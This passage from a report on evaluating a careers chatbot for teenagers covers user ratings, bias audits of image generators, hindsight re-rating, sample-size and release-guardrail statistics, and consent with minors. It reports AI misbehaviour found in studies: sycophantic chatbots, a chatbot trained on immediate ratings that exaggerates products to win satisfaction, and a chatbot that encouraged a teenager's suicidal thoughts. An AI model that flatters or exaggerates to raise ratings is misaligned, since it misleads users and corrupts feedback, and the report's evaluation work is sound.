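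*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a useful design for such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. Each week, the researchers measured whether people preferred advice from AI or humans. The neutral chatbot let them tell whether a difference came from the flattery or the challenge, which the earlier experiments on sycophancy could not do. However, the group without a chatbot had nothing to do between the first and last surveys. Any difference from that group could come from thinking about personal problems 12 times, so the careers trial gives its comparison group a website to use.

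Weidinger and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI system at three levels: what it can produce, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society. The plan covers only the first two levels. If fewer girls across a country apply for engineering courses, the company won't learn this from its own users. It would need data from schools and universities.

The plan still includes user ratings because people do catch some mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US. In it, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those asked who answered the question said they checked its output at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and teenagers may check less than adults. But a user can look up the entry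 requirements for nursing, so a low rating for a wrong answer about them is useful evidence.

### Asking about a concrete case

Asking users "Was this helpful?" is unlikely to prompt anyone to mention a stereotype. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested more specific questions on 960 US adults. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe. Some read only about the request, while others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that used a cereal containing nuts.

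Participants who had read only about the request mostly named failures they could see in an output when they said what could go wrong. Made-up information came up in 27% of responses and poor output in 28%, while few responses mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. One participant, asked for a general opinion of AI, called it "non biased and fact based".

People also named more kinds of risk in response to the scenarios than to a general question about AI's impact. They mostly answered the general question with effects on society, such as job losses. In response to the scenarios, they also mentioned physical injury, financial loss and legal trouble. The comparison is imperfect, because the general question asked people to explain their opinion, while the scenario questions asked them to imagine a failure. The sample was also unusually familiar with AI, with 93% using at least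 one generative tool.

The careers team could therefore describe a girl who asks about becoming an electrician, show people the ten pictures she would get, and ask them who is missing and what she might conclude. No study cited here has tested the question "Who is missing?" on its own, and it could lead people to name a group just to give an answer. To check for this, the team should show some people a balanced set. If they name missing women just as often, the answers are weak evidence about the pictures.

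### Showing whole sets of pictures

Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Twice*, tested whether people notice more when they see more pictures. Fifteen participants entered a prompt, judged eight pictures from one image generator, then saw those pictures beside 24 more from three other generators. One participant, who had asked for an intern working in Pittsburgh, noticed only that everyone in the first eight pictures was outdoors. After seeing all 32, the participant noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks.

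Four participants described switching from individual pictures to overall patterns, though the paper's summary says most did. The study had no comparison group that looked at the first eight pictures twice without seeing the others, so participants could have made some of the discoveries just because they looked again and were asked to report anything new. The researchers call for controlled experiments to measure the benefit.

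Software can help people sort a set of generated pictures. *Vipera* (2025) describes a tool that charts attributes such as gender across the set and highlights the pictures counted in each bar. Its worked example uses 15 pictures of doctors. A sample that small is enough to raise a suspicion, but a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the team still needs its 200 pictures per career.

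### Letting users look for problems

Users can also run their own audits. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) introduced the term in its title to describe how ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that experts' audits often miss serious problems that users quickly find after release. Even if most users miss a harm or never mention it in a rating, a few who investigate and compare notes can expose it.

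In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website for such audits and tried it with 45 university students, who submitted 164 reports on Stable Diffusion. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until they appeared beside pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About 74% of the reports compared different prompts. But students spent most of their time on the comparison page, and no group worked without it, so the study can't show how many problems they would have found anyway.

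One question on the report form was why an output could be harmful, and to whom. A later question was what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. Developers may not adopt the proposed fix, but it often makes clear what the user objected to. The careers team could copy both questions.

The students' reports clustered on familiar topics. Of 205 labels for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. The website showed students which topics others had neglected, and 12 of them said this encouraged them to explore those topics, but a large gap in coverage remained. The team can't assume that a harm is rare just because the auditors didn't report it.

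Teenagers can do this testing too. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions. Halfway through, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias. The share of prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% before the lesson to 48% afterwards. Later, one teenager used a comparison tool and saw that the generator had drawn mostly men for "soccer player" and mostly women for "ballet dancer".

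The study had no comparison group, and the teenagers knew what the researchers were interested in because the lesson had included examples of biased search results. They also paid less attention to other problems, and the share of prompts that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%. If the careers team teaches its testers about stereotypes, it should have other testers look for false information.

### Asking again after a delay

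A teenager who rates career advice right after getting it has not yet acted on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being and intentions right after the conversation, then asked two weeks later what people had done.

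The careers team could do the same by asking for a second rating after two weeks. By then, a teenager may have spoken to a teacher or changed a school subject. In the trial, many people had acted by that time, but the trial did not test whether a delayed rating detects more harm than an immediate one. Some people won't answer, others will have forgotten the conversation, and two weeks is too soon to know whether a career suits someone.

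### Asking again once the consequences are known

The team could also tell people how the advice turned out before asking for a second rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train chatbots in *RLHS*. They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps.

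1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. Another model, playing the part of the outside world, reveals whether the product meets the shopper's needs.
3. The simulated shopper then judges which of two such experiences was better.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these judgements.

The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't get a better judgement by making a bad product sound good.

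The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

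| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of people's decisions.

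This is good evidence for informed re-rating when somebody can check the outcome within minutes. Liang and colleagues also tested advice on choosing courses, which is closer to the careers assistant, but only with simulated users. They acknowledge that their method may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as in a career.

If a chatbot gave a girl the wrong entry requirements for engineering, telling her the real ones could change her rating of it. She still wouldn't know whether the pictures had put her off engineering. The team could show her the full set of pictures and the results of its trial, then ask for a new rating, but nobody has tested this.

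### How many conversations and people the team needs

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous reply, a team needs to review about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no dangerous reply is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 3,000. In general, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the rate.

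If the team finds no cases in 3,000 conversations, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But an assistant that has 100,000 conversations a week could still give nearly 100 dangerous replies in that time. The calculation assumes that graders recognise every case. If they miss half, the team needs 6,000 conversations for the same confidence. And 3,000 conversations with the same 100 teenagers would be much less informative than one conversation each with 3,000 teenagers, because a few teenagers might account for all the cases.

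The longitudinal trial needs a different calculation. Suppose the team scores teenagers on how many careers they would consider and wants to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a change of two points.

With *n* people in each of two groups, chance typically shifts the difference between their averages by about one standard error, which is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, setting 2.8 × √(2/*n*) equal to 0.1 gives *n* ≈ 1,570, or about 1,600 people per group.

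Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 6,300 per group. For the original effect, the team has to recruit almost 2,000 teenagers per group if a fifth of them drop out. It can reduce these numbers by also measuring the outcome before the trial. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number of people needed.

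### Deciding whether to release

The simplest release rule combines all measures into one score, which can hide an increase in harm. Suppose an update raises satisfaction from 80 to 84 out of 100 and the share of harmful conversations from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the team averages satisfaction with the percentage of harmless conversations, the score rises from 89.95 to 91.75, even though at 100,000 conversations a week the number of harmful ones rises from 100 to 500. Giving harm ten times the weight would cancel the gain in satisfaction, but the most important ethical decision, how much harm to accept for more satisfaction, would then be hidden in the choice of a weight.

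*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify keeps its measures separate. Spotify recommends a release only if at least one success measure improves and every "guardrail" measure passes. A guardrail measure passes only if the data show that it has not worsened by more than a margin set in advance. Spotify also looks for significant declines in all of its measures and checks that the experiment worked properly. The example guardrail is podcast listening, but the careers team could use harm measures instead.

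Under this rule, the team must show that the new version is unlikely to cause a serious decline. With an ordinary significance test, a trial of 50 teenagers would probably find no significant harm, and the team might take that as permission to release. Under the guardrail rule, a trial that small would usually fail because it couldn't rule out a serious decline. But if the team compares each update only with the last one, small declines can add up. Ten updates that each worsen a measure by 0.09 standard deviations could all pass with a margin of 0.1, so the team should also compare each update with a fixed early version.

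Guardrails can also block harmless updates. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for the number of guardrails when planning the size of a test. To raise the overall chance to 80%, the update needs about a 96% chance of passing each guardrail, which requires about 2,750 people per group if the margin is 0.1 standard deviations.

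False alarms can harm users as well as the company, since a blocked update might have corrected false information about apprenticeships. Automated graders can also cause false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three real cases and produce about 30 false flags. Clinicians should therefore read the flagged conversations before the team acts on the count.

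A harm measure should block a release if the team has good evidence that it detects the harm, and the harm is severe, hard to undo, or falls on people who did not choose the product. A weaker measure, such as an untested score for flattery, should prompt an investigation. For dangerous replies to a teenager in distress, the team may decide that one confirmed case is enough to block. It then has to fix the number of test conversations in advance, because otherwise it could improve its chances of release by testing less. If 1 in 10,000 test conversations produced such a reply, the team would have a 26% chance of finding at least one case in 3,000 conversations and a 95% chance in 30,000.

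### Monitoring after the release

The team can begin with a few schools, which limits how many teenagers a missed problem can affect. It also needs a form for reporting incidents, separate from the rating buttons. Li and colleagues note that people may lack the vocabulary to report harms from AI, so the form should accept a plain description without requiring users to pick a category.

A low number of reports is weak evidence that a harm is rare. In 20,000 conversations a week, a harm that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 would occur about 20 times. If 2% of affected users reported it, the team would get about one report every two and a half weeks. The team therefore also has to examine a random sample of conversations and repeat its main tests whenever the model changes.

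Log analysis needs strict rules about cause. Under the classifier instructions in *Who's in Charge?*, regret counts as evidence that the chatbot distorted someone's actions only if the user connects it to the chatbot's influence, so "I'm so stupid" is not enough. A plan is not evidence of an action either, so a teenager who writes "I'm going to drop chemistry" would not be counted as having dropped it. These rules reduce false alarms but miss anyone who drops chemistry and never mentions it, which is another reason to contact some users later.

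Adult reviewers may also miss things teenagers would understand. Participants in the study by Solyst and colleagues tested slang such as "brain rot", which one participant said only people her age use. Participants also suggested that companies group similar reports and rank them by harm. Some doubted that companies would act on the reports, so the careers team should tell people what it changed in response to them.

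### Consent and safety when the users are minors

The team can carry out most of the plan without teenagers. It can count people in pictures without any participants, and adults or simulated users can play a teenager in distress. Teenagers should join only after the assistant has passed these tests, and the team should never give them a version it believes is harmful just to measure the damage. To study stereotypes, the team can compare its usual pictures with more balanced ones instead of making a more skewed set.

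A trial with minors needs review by an independent ethics board, permission from a parent and the teenager's agreement. Teenagers should be able to stop without losing their pay, and without a teacher learning that they stopped. Participants who know that the trial is about gender stereotypes may change their answers. If the ethics board agrees, the team could tell them that the trial studies how the assistant affects their ideas about careers, and explain the details afterwards.

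As a precaution in their workshops, Solyst and colleagues told teenagers not to enter personal information or anything inappropriate for school, and recorded laptop screens without sound. Even so, one participant typed "why is my" into a search bar and felt uncomfortable when it suggested "why is my wife yelling at me?" Harmless prompts can lead to upsetting results, so a trained adult should be available during every session.

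Over three months, some teenagers will probably tell the assistant about serious distress, whether or not the assistant caused it. Solyst and colleagues mention a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Before the trial starts, the team has to decide who will be alerted, how quickly, and when it will break confidentiality, and tell participants what it has decided. It also needs a rule for ending the trial early, and someone outside the company to apply it.
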